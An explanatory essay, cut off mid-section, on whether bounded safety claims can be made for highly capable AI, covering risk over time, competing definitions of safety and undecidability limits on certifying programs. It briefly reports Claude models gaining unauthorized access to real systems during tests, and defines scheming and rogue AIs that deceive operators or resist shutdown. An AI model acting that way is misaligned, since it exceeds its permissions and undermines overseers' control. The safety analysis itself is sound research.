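# Whether a Bounded Safety Claim Can Be Established for a Highly Capable AI System

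## What a bounded safety claim says

A bounded safety claim is a statement that an AI system has at most a specified chance of causing a named harm, within a specified time and under specified conditions. Claims of this kind come from older branches of engineering. In 1965, Britain's nuclear industry adopted the safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the spread of safety cases to cars, healthcare, tall buildings and AI.

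It is much less clear whether anyone can establish such a claim for a highly capable system, meaning an AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most tasks, and even less clear for a superintelligence, which far exceeds them. The system might be unsafe, or it might be safe without anyone being able to show it. People often confuse these two problems.

By late 2026 the question is practical because companies now give long jobs to AI agents. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that such agents will always behave as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security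 tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

### The six parts

Five of the six parts of a claim fit in one line:

P(harm within T, given system S in conditions C) ≤ p

If system S runs in conditions C, the probability that the harm happens within time T is at most p. The sixth part, confidence, applies to this whole statement.

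*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a bounded safety claim for an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 model to write its product code. The claim is that the agent's chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000.

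- *S, the system.* For RobotCorp this is a particular version of the model together with its scaffold (the software that feeds the model tasks and carries out its commands) and its set of permissions. The claim also covers updates during the three months, but after any update the agent loses the right to merge code until RobotCorp has tested it again. It matters a good deal where the boundary of S runs. Google DeepMind had earlier argued that its model could not do severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its operators do not share. That argument leaned on the oversight inside Google, and a customer who buys the model does not get the oversight with it.

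- *The harm.* RobotCorp counts a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. These thresholds replace the phrase "severe harm", which DeepMind had left undefined. Other claims concern far larger harms and ask far less of the system, for instance only that it does not eventually kill everyone.

- *T, the horizon.* The agent's three months are the window for the claim, but RobotCorp counts harm over the whole life of the products that contain the agent's code. A robot that injures two people in five years' time, because of a line the agent wrote this month, still counts against the claim.

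- *C, the conditions.* These are the surroundings and safeguards that the claim takes for granted. RobotCorp's include hard physical limits on the robot that no software can override, and a checking environment to which the agent cannot write. If a condition turns out to be false, the claim gives no information about what will happen. "No internet access" was a condition of this sort in Anthropic's tests.

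- *p, the probability bound.* RobotCorp divides its 1 in 10,000 like a budget. Harm involving human malice gets 1 in 20,000, and the agent's honest mistakes and its scheming get 1 in 40,000 each. The sum is a safe ceiling even if these categories overlap. A kind of harm that belonged to none of them would break it. Published claims about real systems often have no p at all: in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section headings grade risks as "low", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by an outside evaluation group, agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. Two people can agree on "low" while having in mind numbers a hundredfold apart.

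The bound p concerns how likely the harm is, while confidence concerns how well the evidence supports that bound. For example, someone can put the chance of rolling a six at 1 in 6 for both a casino die and a homemade one, but be far surer of the figure for the casino die. A statistician may express confidence as a number, such as 95%, for how often the method behind the bound gives a correct bound over many uses. In a one-off case, people usually mean a degree of belief. RobotCorp's claim doesn't include a confidence level. Barrett and colleagues list, among the open weaknesses of their example, that nobody has derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how confident anyone should be in it.

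### Defined, true, shown, accepted

Four separate questions arise about any bounded safety claim: whether it is well defined, whether it is true, whether anyone can show that it is true, and whether the bound is low enough to accept.

A claim is well defined if two people who knew all the facts would agree on whether it held. Many safety claims fail this test. Part of the argument RobotCorp inherited from DeepMind depends on whether the model has "basic situational awareness", roughly a working knowledge of what it is and who is watching it. Barrett and colleagues object that the term is too vague to determine which test results would confirm or refute the claim. A precisely worded claim can still fail to address what matters, which is why engineers distinguish verification from validation. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities written by AI scientists from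 11 countries, defines verification as justifying that a system meets its specification, and validation as ensuring that the specification and the system meet people's needs.

A safety claim can be true even when the person checking it cannot show that it is. Suppose a sealed box has a button connected to nothing, so pressing it is safe. An inspector may press the button a hundred times but may not open the box. A hundred harmless presses prove very little, because a box with a bomb set to go off on the thousandth press would give the same results. If allowed to open the box, the inspector could settle the question in a minute. Whether someone can show that a claim is true therefore depends on their tools and permissions as well as on the system.

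RobotCorp defined its claim carefully but marked nearly all the evidence for the code-oversight controls as still to be gathered. It does not argue that the agent is safe to deploy today.

A safety claim can be supported in roughly three ways. A proof derives the claim from stated premises by valid steps, so the only remaining doubt is whether the premises are true of the real system. For statistical evidence, evaluators count failures in trials and calculate which failure rates are consistent with that count, which is informative only if the trials resemble real use. Expert judgement relies on experience with similar systems. It can address questions that proof and statistics cannot, but it gives outsiders no calculation to check.

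Any bounded safety claim can fail because an assumption is false, as happened on the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket's guidance software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Engineers had found seven variables that could crash the software by growing too large for the format that stored them. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, reasoning that each had either a physical limit or a wide margin of safety. The software would have worked if that had been true. But Ariane 5 flew a different early path and built up much more horizontal speed, which made one of the three variables overflow. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed for the same reason an instant earlier. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

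Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. But readers can't tell whether a premise is true from the text alone. Barrett and colleagues instead use a working definition, under which an argument is sound if it is valid and its steps are so well justified that people can accept them as true. An argument that is sound in this sense can still have a false premise.

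Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound in the strict sense. A risk report supplies P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is right. The number a decision needs is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening when the argument is flawed, that possibility alone adds a risk of one in a million, so the real risk is about a thousand times the reported one. The same calculation applies to RobotCorp's more modest bound of 1 in 10,000. If its finished argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument meant a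 5% chance of harm, the total risk would be about 6 in 10,000, six times the bound.

One might object that extra doubt could just as well push the estimate down. In general it could, but when the reported number is tiny, almost any value for the flawed case is larger. The size of the correction is harder to know. Ord and colleagues concede that P(X|not A) is mostly guesswork, and their one in a thousand for a flawed argument rests on estimated retraction rates for scientific papers. They do have a telling case, though. A particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, ran for five years on a safety argument with a serious gap before two outside researchers noticed and repaired it. The remedy they favor is to add further arguments that do not share the first one's assumptions, since all of them would then have to fail together. (Ariane's backup unit shared everything.)

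No amount of evidence about the system can settle whether a bound is low enough. That depends on how severe the harm would be and who would bear it. A one in a million chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths and deserves serious thought, but few people would worry about the same chance of a house fire. Reviewers took DeepMind's "severe harm" to start at $1 billion, a threshold far above the loss many of its customers could tolerate.

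### How risk adds up over time

Of the six parts, the horizon is the one whose effect people most often underestimate. Suppose that in every year in which the harm has not yet happened, it has the same chance r of happening. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r. The chance of getting through T years is (1 − r)^T, so the chance that the harm happens at some point is

1 − (1 − r)^T

| Yearly risk r | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
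|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A yearly risk of 0.1% gives a total risk of about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years is accurate enough for short periods. Over a thousand years it would give 100%, which is too high because it counts the later years in full even if the harm has already happened.

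The formula can also be solved for the annual risk, r. To keep the total risk under 1% over 1,000 years, (1 − r)^1000 must stay above 0.99, so r can be no more than about 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year. That is a hundredth of the 0.1% a year that seemed acceptable over a decade.

T need not be measured in years. RobotCorp's figure of 1 in 10,000 covers one quarter, and if the company renewed the claim every quarter for ten years, the total risk would be about 0.4%. A small risk for each installation can also add up to a much larger one across many installations. If a thousand companies each ran such an agent for a single quarter, and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one suffered the harm would be 9.5%.

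If the yearly risk r is constant and above zero, the total risk approaches 100% as T grows. A claim with no end date can therefore hold only if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. Present methods are far from supporting figures like 1 in 100,000 a year. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even over a few months.

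## Weak and strong definitions of safety

Two people who disagree about whether a highly capable AI could ever be safe may both be right if they mean different things by "safe". One may mean that the AI never kills everyone, the other that it never kills fifty people. A weak definition of safety is easier to meet than a strong one, but few definitions are weak or strong in every respect. Each has to specify a harm, a time horizon, a probability and a scope (the systems and events it covers), and many combine a low standard for one of these with a very high standard for another.

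### Seven definitions

The philosopher Forrest Landry uses the weakest definition of safety. He argues that nobody could keep a self-sustaining general AI safe in the long run. By "safe" he means only that the AI "does not eventually kill us all", so one that killed half of humanity and then stopped would count as safe.

Remmelt Ellen and others who work with Landry have put the idea in physical terms. Under their minimum-threshold definition, AI is safe as long as the conditions it changes around the Earth stay "within the environmental range that humans need to survive". This is not quite equivalent to Landry's version. Read narrowly, it would count an AI as safe even if it shot everyone, provided it left the air and the climate alone. But the physical definition refers to things that people can measure, such as temperature and oxygen, while an engineer using Landry's own wording would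 have nothing to measure until people started dying.

Both versions cover a very long time. Landry's circle takes "long term" to mean forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice, while *Designing for perpetual control*, a later essay in the same vein, uses a horizon of hundreds of years. A longer horizon requires a lower yearly risk. Both versions also cover the machine as first switched on and every later modification of it.

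*AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets a numerical standard for safety. Yudkowsky would accept an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that carried out one decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Taken literally, this standard would allow a system that was certain to kill 900 million people, or one with a 49% chance of killing all eight billion. The feat must be large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Without that condition, a safe system is easy to find, and Yudkowsky gives a sponge as an example.

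Yudkowsky doesn't think the exact percentage matters much because, he argues, anyone who could reduce the risk from near certainty to 50% could get it below 5% "with only slightly more effort". Whether that is true depends on how a highly capable AI would fail. If it either cares about keeping people alive or doesn't, one breakthrough might remove nearly all the risk. But if there are many independent routes to disaster, developers have to block each of them, and going from 50% to 5% could be most of the work.

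The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, defines safety as avoiding a "loss of control" scenario, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet, "with humans sidelined, or dead". An AI has gone rogue if it seeks power, for instance by deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown, when neither its user nor its designer intended it to. A rogue takeover in which nobody died would therefore be a safety failure by Carlsmith's definition, but not by Landry's. Carlsmith would not call it a loss of control if people handed power to AIs voluntarily, and he would not call an AI rogue for killing a billion people because its user told it to.

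Legislators have picked far smaller harms. California's law on frontier AI, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, defines a "catastrophic risk" partly by a body count. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to one of two harms: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

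- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible elsewhere, and from lawful activity of the federal government. It sets no numerical probability and no time limit. Large developers must publish how they set their own thresholds, which leaves much of the choice to them. Because the definition counts only harm from a single incident, it would exclude a model that contributed to one death in each of ten thousand separate incidents. It would probably also exclude the slow change to the planet that worries Landry.

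OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written partly to comply with this law, has nearly the same thresholds: more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident. OpenAI doesn't count serious injuries, but it gives these figures as examples of a wider category, "severe harm", and adds harmful manipulation, which is not on California's list. It deploys a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", again without giving a number. OpenAI also has a separate Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently.

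The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), sets the highest standard. He concludes that people can at best hope for "Safer AI", never "100% Safe AI", and that this isn't good enough when humanity's existence is at stake. For such risks, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". His conclusion concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that a fixed tic-tac-toe program meets the standard, because someone can verify its source code.

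Yampolskiy's time horizon is just as demanding. In 2024 the podcast host Lex Fridman asked him how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilization. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he asked about the time frame, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy did not limit his answer to that period. He compared controlling a superintelligence to building "a perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion.

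The table lists the definitions roughly by the severity of the harm they count as failure, starting with the most severe. The ratings describe how hard each standard is to meet.

| Definition | Harm | Horizon | Probability | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landry: "does not eventually kill us all" | Weak: everyone dies | Extreme: forever, or over 1,000 years in practice | Not stated | Extreme: the AI and all its later versions |
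| Minimum threshold | Weak: Earth leaves the range humans need | Extreme: the same | Not stated | Extreme: the same |
| Yudkowsky | Weak: over a billion deaths | Not stated | Very weak: under 50% | Strong: an AGI able to change the course of history |
| Carlsmith | Moderate: rogue AIs dominate the planet | Weak: no lasting safety required | Not stated | Strong: superintelligent agents |
| SB 53 | Strong: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not stated | Not stated: "foreseeable and material" | Narrow: single incidents of three kinds |
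| OpenAI | Strong: over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, among others | Not stated | Not stated: "acceptable levels" | Narrow: the company's own most advanced models |
| Yampolskiy | Strong: humanity is no longer safely in control | Extreme: forever | Extreme: zero | Extreme: self-improving superintelligence |

### Why there is no single scale

Only Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy give figures for probability, and their figures are very far apart. Yudkowsky writes that he is not asking for "absolute certainty", which is more or less what Yampolskiy requires, though people often group the two together as pessimists about AI.

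There is a simple test for whether one safety claim is stronger than another. Suppose someone has established that for every system in a set S, the chance of harm H within time T is at most p. That also establishes a second claim, with S′, H′, T′ and p′, if

H′ ⊆ H, T′ ≤ T, p′ ≥ p and S′ ⊆ S

and the conditions of use are the same. Here H′ ⊆ H means that every event that counts as harm in the second claim also counts in the first. All four parts of the test have to hold. If any of them fails, the first claim could be true and the second false.

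Neither of the following two claims establishes the other. The first uses California's death toll, without the single-incident rule, and is that an AI has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing more than 50 people. The second uses Landry's definition and is that the AI has at most a 1% chance of killing everyone within a thousand years. The first claim covers much smaller harms, but even if it held in each of the thousand years, it would only keep the total risk below about 9.5%, and some or all of that could be the risk of extinction. An AI that killed 51 people every week for a thousand years, about 2.7 million in all, would violate the first claim but still satisfy Landry's definition.

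The phrase "even the weakest definition of safety" is ambiguous. Landry's definition is about as weak as possible in the harm it rules out, but any claim that uses it has to hold for longer than most states have existed, and for machines that nobody has designed yet.

### Lowering the bar to succeed, and lowering it to fail

A builder may choose a weak definition to make success easier, as Carlsmith openly does. To solve the alignment problem in his sense, people must avoid loss of control, build superintelligent agents and become able to use those agents' main abilities safely. They don't have to know how to build still more powerful systems safely or keep up with reckless competitors, or be sure of avoiding loss of control over the next few decades. Carlsmith leaves these harder problems out because safe superintelligent helpers could then work on them. If the helpers reported that they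 could see no safe way to go further, he argues, people working alone would not have done any better.

This is a sensible way to choose a research target, but the word "solved" could easily mislead, because most people who heard it would assume that the danger had passed. Carlsmith himself warns that a solution in his sense isn't "enough on its own" where competitive pressure continues.

Landry and Ellen use a weaker definition for the opposite reason. They want to show that safety is impossible, and that conclusion is stronger when safety requires less. If nobody can keep people alive, nobody can keep them alive and free, or alive and happy. Ellen therefore asks whether AGI would eventually cause human extinction before considering whose preferences it should follow. This strategy is sound only if the other parts of the definition are also modest, and Landry's time horizon is far from modest.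 *Designing for perpetual control* states that the longer the term, the more the problem resembles perpetual control. Someone could accept Landry's whole argument about control and still believe that RobotCorp can establish its claim about the next three months.

Yudkowsky also uses a weak definition of safety to make a different pessimistic point. He told critics who thought he wanted mathematical proof, or an AI with perfect values, that present methods are not on course to produce even an AGI that leaves survivors. He doesn't think this is impossible in principle, and says that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

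Yampolskiy argues for impossibility from a strong definition of safety, which considerably limits what he can conclude. Even if 100% safety is out of reach, it doesn't follow that 99.99% is. His focus on the hardest case, self-improving superintelligence, limits his conclusion in a similar way. As he says, a method that worked for that case would let people handle simpler systems too. But if every method failed there, it would still be an open question whether simpler systems could be made safe. He answers that technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case anyway, which is a forecast about what they will build.

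The standard can also rise in the course of an argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks Yampolskiy's podcast case into numbered premises. One is that guaranteeing permanent safety amounts to creating the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. An unstated premise, surely true, is that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. But most bugs don't kill anyone, and a bounded safety claim requires only that bugs be very unlikely to cause the named harm. Yampolskiy would reply that with superintelligence "we don't get a second chance", whereas a bank can restore a hacked account. This is a strong reason to want p to be tiny, but it doesn't show that p has to be zero.

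*We have no science of safe AI*, a report Yampolskiy co-wrote with Janků, Reddel and others, takes a less absolute position. It recommends safety cases, which it describes as arguments that a system is "unlikely to cause a catastrophe". The standard should rise with what a system can do, regardless of what its owner uses it for. A drone built to take family photos would get the same scrutiny as a military one if it could carry heavy payloads. On this view, RobotCorp could not justify a low standard by pointing out that its agent only writes code for robots.

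### Three objections to weak definitions

Landry's definition of safety requires only that people survive, so a future in which a few thousand people live on in misery would satisfy it. Yampolskiy notes that extinction may not be the worst outcome, because an AI might cause suffering on a vast scale. The weakness of the definition doesn't undermine an impossibility argument, since a future can't be good for people unless they survive, and if survival can't be guaranteed, neither can a good future. But it is a serious problem for a builder, because even a true claim that the AI won't kill everyone would not, by itself, give anyone a reason to switch it on.

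*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Gerrit Großmann, 2026) argues that alignment is not well defined. Großmann writes that people call an AI misaligned either because it departed from a specified target or because it led to harm. The second sense applies only after harm has occurred. After any disaster, someone can say that nobody intended it, so "misalignment" can explain every failure and no test could refute it. Harm is also an unreliable sign of misalignment, since an aligned system might cause harm by accident and a misaligned one might happen to cause none.

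Großmann imagines an AI that in 2000 invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. By the standards of the time, it would have done what its makers wanted. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, the AI would count as misaligned under a test based on consequences, and it is unclear how long to wait before deciding.

Großmann is writing about alignment, but the argument also applies to safety, and especially to Landry's "eventually". That word sets no date on which anyone could declare that the AI had passed, and a failure would leave nobody alive to report it.

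One reply draws on Großmann's own remedy, which is to fix the target in advance. He compares this to negligence law, where courts judge an action by what someone could have known at the time. A bounded safety claim similarly specifies the harm, the horizon and the probability before the system runs. If someone had claimed in 2000 that the invention was very unlikely to cause mass deaths within 20 years, a disaster in 2026 would not make that claim false, although it might show that 20 years was a foolish horizon. The claim is also about a chance, so one outcome rarely settles it, just as rain doesn't prove that a forecast of a 10% chance of rain was wrong.

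Großmann also argues that alignment is ill-defined because people disagree about what an AI should aim for, their behavior is poor evidence of what they want, and their values change, partly because of AI itself. Even a narrow task such as removing bias from a language system requires moral choices. Researchers who tried it removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". A definition based on survival avoids most of these problems because hardly anyone disputes that the death of everyone would be a failure. This is probably the greatest advantage of weak definitions.

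Großmann considers a similar defense, that alignment is only meant to prevent catastrophes. He answers that this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, when in a complex society small changes can build on each other and cross thresholds that nobody foresaw. His answer shows how hard the definition would be to apply, but it doesn't seem to refute the definition itself, because people can define death without knowing what will cause it.

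"People survive" is too vague to serve as a specification, because engineers need a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. People need suitable air temperature, pressure and oxygen, but they also depend on crops, clean water and the absence of countless poisons, including some that no one has made yet. Landry's circle argues that nobody could track all of this. Engineers would also need a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings, to work out how each action would affect these conditions.

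Großmann gives an example in which even a very good world model might not help, because the fact that makes the AI's work dangerous might not exist when the AI does it. A drug company asks an AI to optimize a protein interaction for a treatment, and as far as anyone knows, the request is harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same work could now help someone do harm.

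One way around this is to use a stricter rule that is easier to check. An elevator inspector checks the brakes and whether the cables can hold several times the permitted load. Engineers know that an elevator that passes is very unlikely to fall, so the inspector doesn't have to verify directly that it will never kill anyone. The equivalent for an AI might be a rule that it can send nothing out of a sealed building except answers to mathematical questions. If the rule ensures survival, nobody has to list everything that people need to live.

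However, the rule forbids many harmless and useful actions, and the stricter it is, the closer the AI comes to Yudkowsky's sponge. Someone also has to show that obeying the rule would keep people alive, which again requires a world model. That is manageable for an AI that only answers mathematical questions, but it is hard to say what the rule would be for one that runs power stations and chip factories.

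## Why no general procedure can certify every safe system

Even if engineers could write an exact rule for what an AI must never do, someone would still have to check that a given system obeys it. No one can build a universal checker, a program that would take the code of any AI system, always finish, and always report correctly whether the system will ever break the rule. This follows from a proof from 1936, and most claims that AI safety is mathematically unverifiable rest on that proof or a closely related one.

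### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten to zero. Others run forever, such as one that starts at one and keeps adding one until it reaches a negative number. The halting problem is to determine, from a program's code and input, whether the program will finish. Running the program answers this only if it finishes. If it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never.

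Alan Turing proved that no single procedure solves the halting problem for every program. The argument takes three steps:

1. Suppose someone has written a checker, D, that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and always reports correctly whether the program halts.
2. A programmer can then write a program, G, that takes another program's code, uses D to find out whether that program halts when it receives its own code as input, and does the opposite. If D's answer is "halts", G loops forever. If D's answer is "runs forever", G stops.
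3. Now run G on its own code. Whatever D answers about G, G does the opposite, so D is wrong about G. That contradicts step 1, and D cannot exist.

Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, which means no single procedure can answer every case correctly in finite time. Many individual cases are still easy, like the two counting programs above.

There is also an asymmetry that matters for safety. Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no method can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never halts. If such a method existed, a programmer could run it alongside the program, and one of the two would eventually show whether the program halts, which would solve the halting problem.

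In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. Under Rice's theorem, a property is undecidable if it depends only on a program's behavior and some programs have it while others lack it. Properties of the code itself, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, can be easy to check.

A procedure that could always determine whether a program ever prints "hello" would also solve the halting problem. To test whether a program M halts, we could build a new program that runs M with its output hidden and then runs Q, a program known to print "hello". The new program prints "hello" if M halts and stays silent if M runs forever, so checking it for "hello" would tell us whether M halts. The same construction works for properties that a silent, endlessly looping program satisfies, such as "never harms anyone", if Q is instead a program that violates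 the property.

### A program that does harm only if another program stops

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It makes generous assumptions, including that the people in charge have a precise definition of harm and a reliable way to block any program. They still need a function, Harm(R, D), that computes whether program R would harm people if it ran with the state of the world, D, as its input. With that function, they could contain R by blocking it whenever the answer is yes and letting it run otherwise.

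To show that nobody can write Harm, they describe a two-line program that takes any program T and any input I:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

The first line runs T on I inside the computer, where it cannot affect anyone. The second calls a routine that injures people. The computer reaches the second line only if T halts, so HaltHarm injures people if and only if T halts on I. Applying a working Harm function to HaltHarm would therefore determine whether T halts on I, for every T and I, which Turing proved no program can do.

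The result so far concerns all programs, but an AI is only one program. Alfonseca and colleagues extend it to a single AI by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and that its input may contain the code of any program. Under that assumption, even one fixed AI raises infinitely many questions, one for each input, and no procedure can answer them all.

The next month, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepted the proof but rejected the conclusion that AI safety is impossible. Rice's theorem concerns programs in general, but engineers judge particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

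CSER also challenges the premise that a highly capable AI would run arbitrary programs. Developers could build one that doesn't, and a capable system would have little reason to run them, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Turing remarked that a person with paper, pencil and eraser is in effect a universal machine. People can work through any program by hand, but that doesn't make their behavior unpredictable in principle.

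CSER has the stronger argument, as the proof itself shows. HaltHarm's first line is harmless for every possible T, because T runs in isolation. This guarantee covers infinitely many programs and doesn't require solving the halting problem. The same kind of argument could be made for the safety of an AI that ran all outside code in a sealed environment. Alfonseca and colleagues would answer that such restrictions suit train scheduling, where engineers already use formal verification, but not a machine that people want to use against epidemics, poverty and climate change. That may be right, but it is a judgement about which machines would be useful, and computability theory has no bearing on it.

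They also concede more than their title suggests, writing that a checker would, in the best case, have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't lead to nuclear war, and people open apps anyway. They say it is not obvious whether the same practical confidence could extend to a superintelligence.

### Catching violations and confirming compliance

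Developers can choose how to build an AI, but they have much less control over the programs that an AI agent writes. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that receives such programs and must decide whether each one may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and test it without a time limit. Every verdict needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. There are three rules: a program must never perform a forbidden operation ("open the safe"), its published report must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request.

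Any violation of the rule about the safe can be certified by the number of steps the program takes to open the safe, which anyone can check by running the program for that long. But no system of certificates can cover every safe program. For any program M, the program "run M, then open the safe" is safe exactly when M runs forever. A system that covered every safe program would therefore have to include a proof for every M that runs forever, which no system of certificates can do.

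The rules on secrets and requests are harder to check, because certificates can cover neither all the violations nor all the compliant programs. Suppose a program publishes one report for each of two secrets. If the reports match so far, they may still differ in the next line. If one report has stopped while the other continues, the program may only be slow to produce the rest. Likewise, a customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow, and answering one customer today doesn't show that the program will answer the next.

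Pérez-Acle shows that all these cases have the same cause. For rules about visible behavior, certificates can cover every compliant program only if, for each one, some finite record of what it did is enough to prove that it complied, whatever it does later. The rule "Publishes a signed statement before acting" meets this condition. Pérez-Acle recommends writing requirements in this form where possible, but that is hard to do for a safety claim, because it is a claim that something will not happen.

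One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which he describes as an open problem, is that no such number exists, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. He ran the program for up to a million steps, and it passed every test. A similar program built on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

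The Goldbach program may well be safe, although nobody can show it. A safety claim about it is much easier to establish if the claim has a time limit. Mathematicians know of no counterexample to the conjecture below 4 × 10^18, and a computer that checked a billion even numbers a second would need more than 60 years to get past that point. It is therefore already established that the program won't open the safe within 60 years on such a computer, but showing that it never will would require a proof of the conjecture.

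Pérez-Acle proves that every rulebook misses some safe programs, however long it is or clever its certificates, and shows how to write one of them. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program therefore can't certify this one. The search never succeeds and the safe stays shut, so the program is safe but uncertified. The program combines the rulebook's checking code with a roughly fixed amount of extra code, however long the rulebook is. When Pérez-Acle built it for four simple checkers, whose code ran from 64 to 409 characters, the extra code was about 940 characters each time.

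### What a time limit changes

A bounded safety claim is decidable because it has a finite horizon. We can find out whether a program opens the safe within T steps by running it for T steps in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no damage.

Pérez-Acle uses another contrary program to prove that no error-free checker can do much better. The program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite, opening the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and doing nothing if it is "forbidden". If the checker finishes well before the time limit, the program still has time to act, and the verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore run for roughly the full T steps on this program.

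He tried the construction on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One ran each program for the full time. Each of the others either ran it for at most half the time, searched the code for the forbidden operation, judged by the program's length, flipped a coin, or gave every program the same verdict. At every limit, the full-time checker was right about its contrary program and the other seven were wrong about theirs.

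A company that wanted an error-free verdict on what arbitrary code would do over three months might therefore have to run the code for about that long on similar hardware. That run would cover only one set of inputs, a small part of what would need checking for RobotCorp's agent, because the agent's surroundings could vary in countless ways.

Because real computers have limited memory, even the claim that one will never open the safe is decidable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it has run for 2^m steps without opening the safe, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it can only repeat itself. But a machine with just 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, and for some programs an error-free checker would need roughly that many steps.

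These results apply to checkers that must give a correct verdict on every program. A quick checker can avoid errors by giving no verdict on some programs.

### Refusing some safe programs

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify everything. Pérez-Acle divides programs into those it must admit, those it must refuse, and safe programs that it may treat either way. His admission theorem states when a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet its duties. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the safe programs that it is obliged to admit. It needs a set A for which

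O ⊆ A ⊆ P

and membership in A must be decidable. In other words, it needs a checkable list that contains everything it has to let in and nothing dangerous. If O is all of P, no such list exists. If O is something modest, the list can be trivial. Programs that load a number, return it and stop are easy to recognize and always safe.

The eBPF verifier in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system already works this way. It admits only add-on programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

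Such a list leaves out some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many, using millions of machines small enough to classify exactly. The simplest list admits only machines that don't contain the forbidden operation. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A more sophisticated list would admit more, so these exclusions reflect how crude the simplest list is and are not a mathematical minimum.

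He also generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, to see how often a time-limited test fails on ordinary programs. Only 1.6% were unsafe. The table gives the results for the safety rule.

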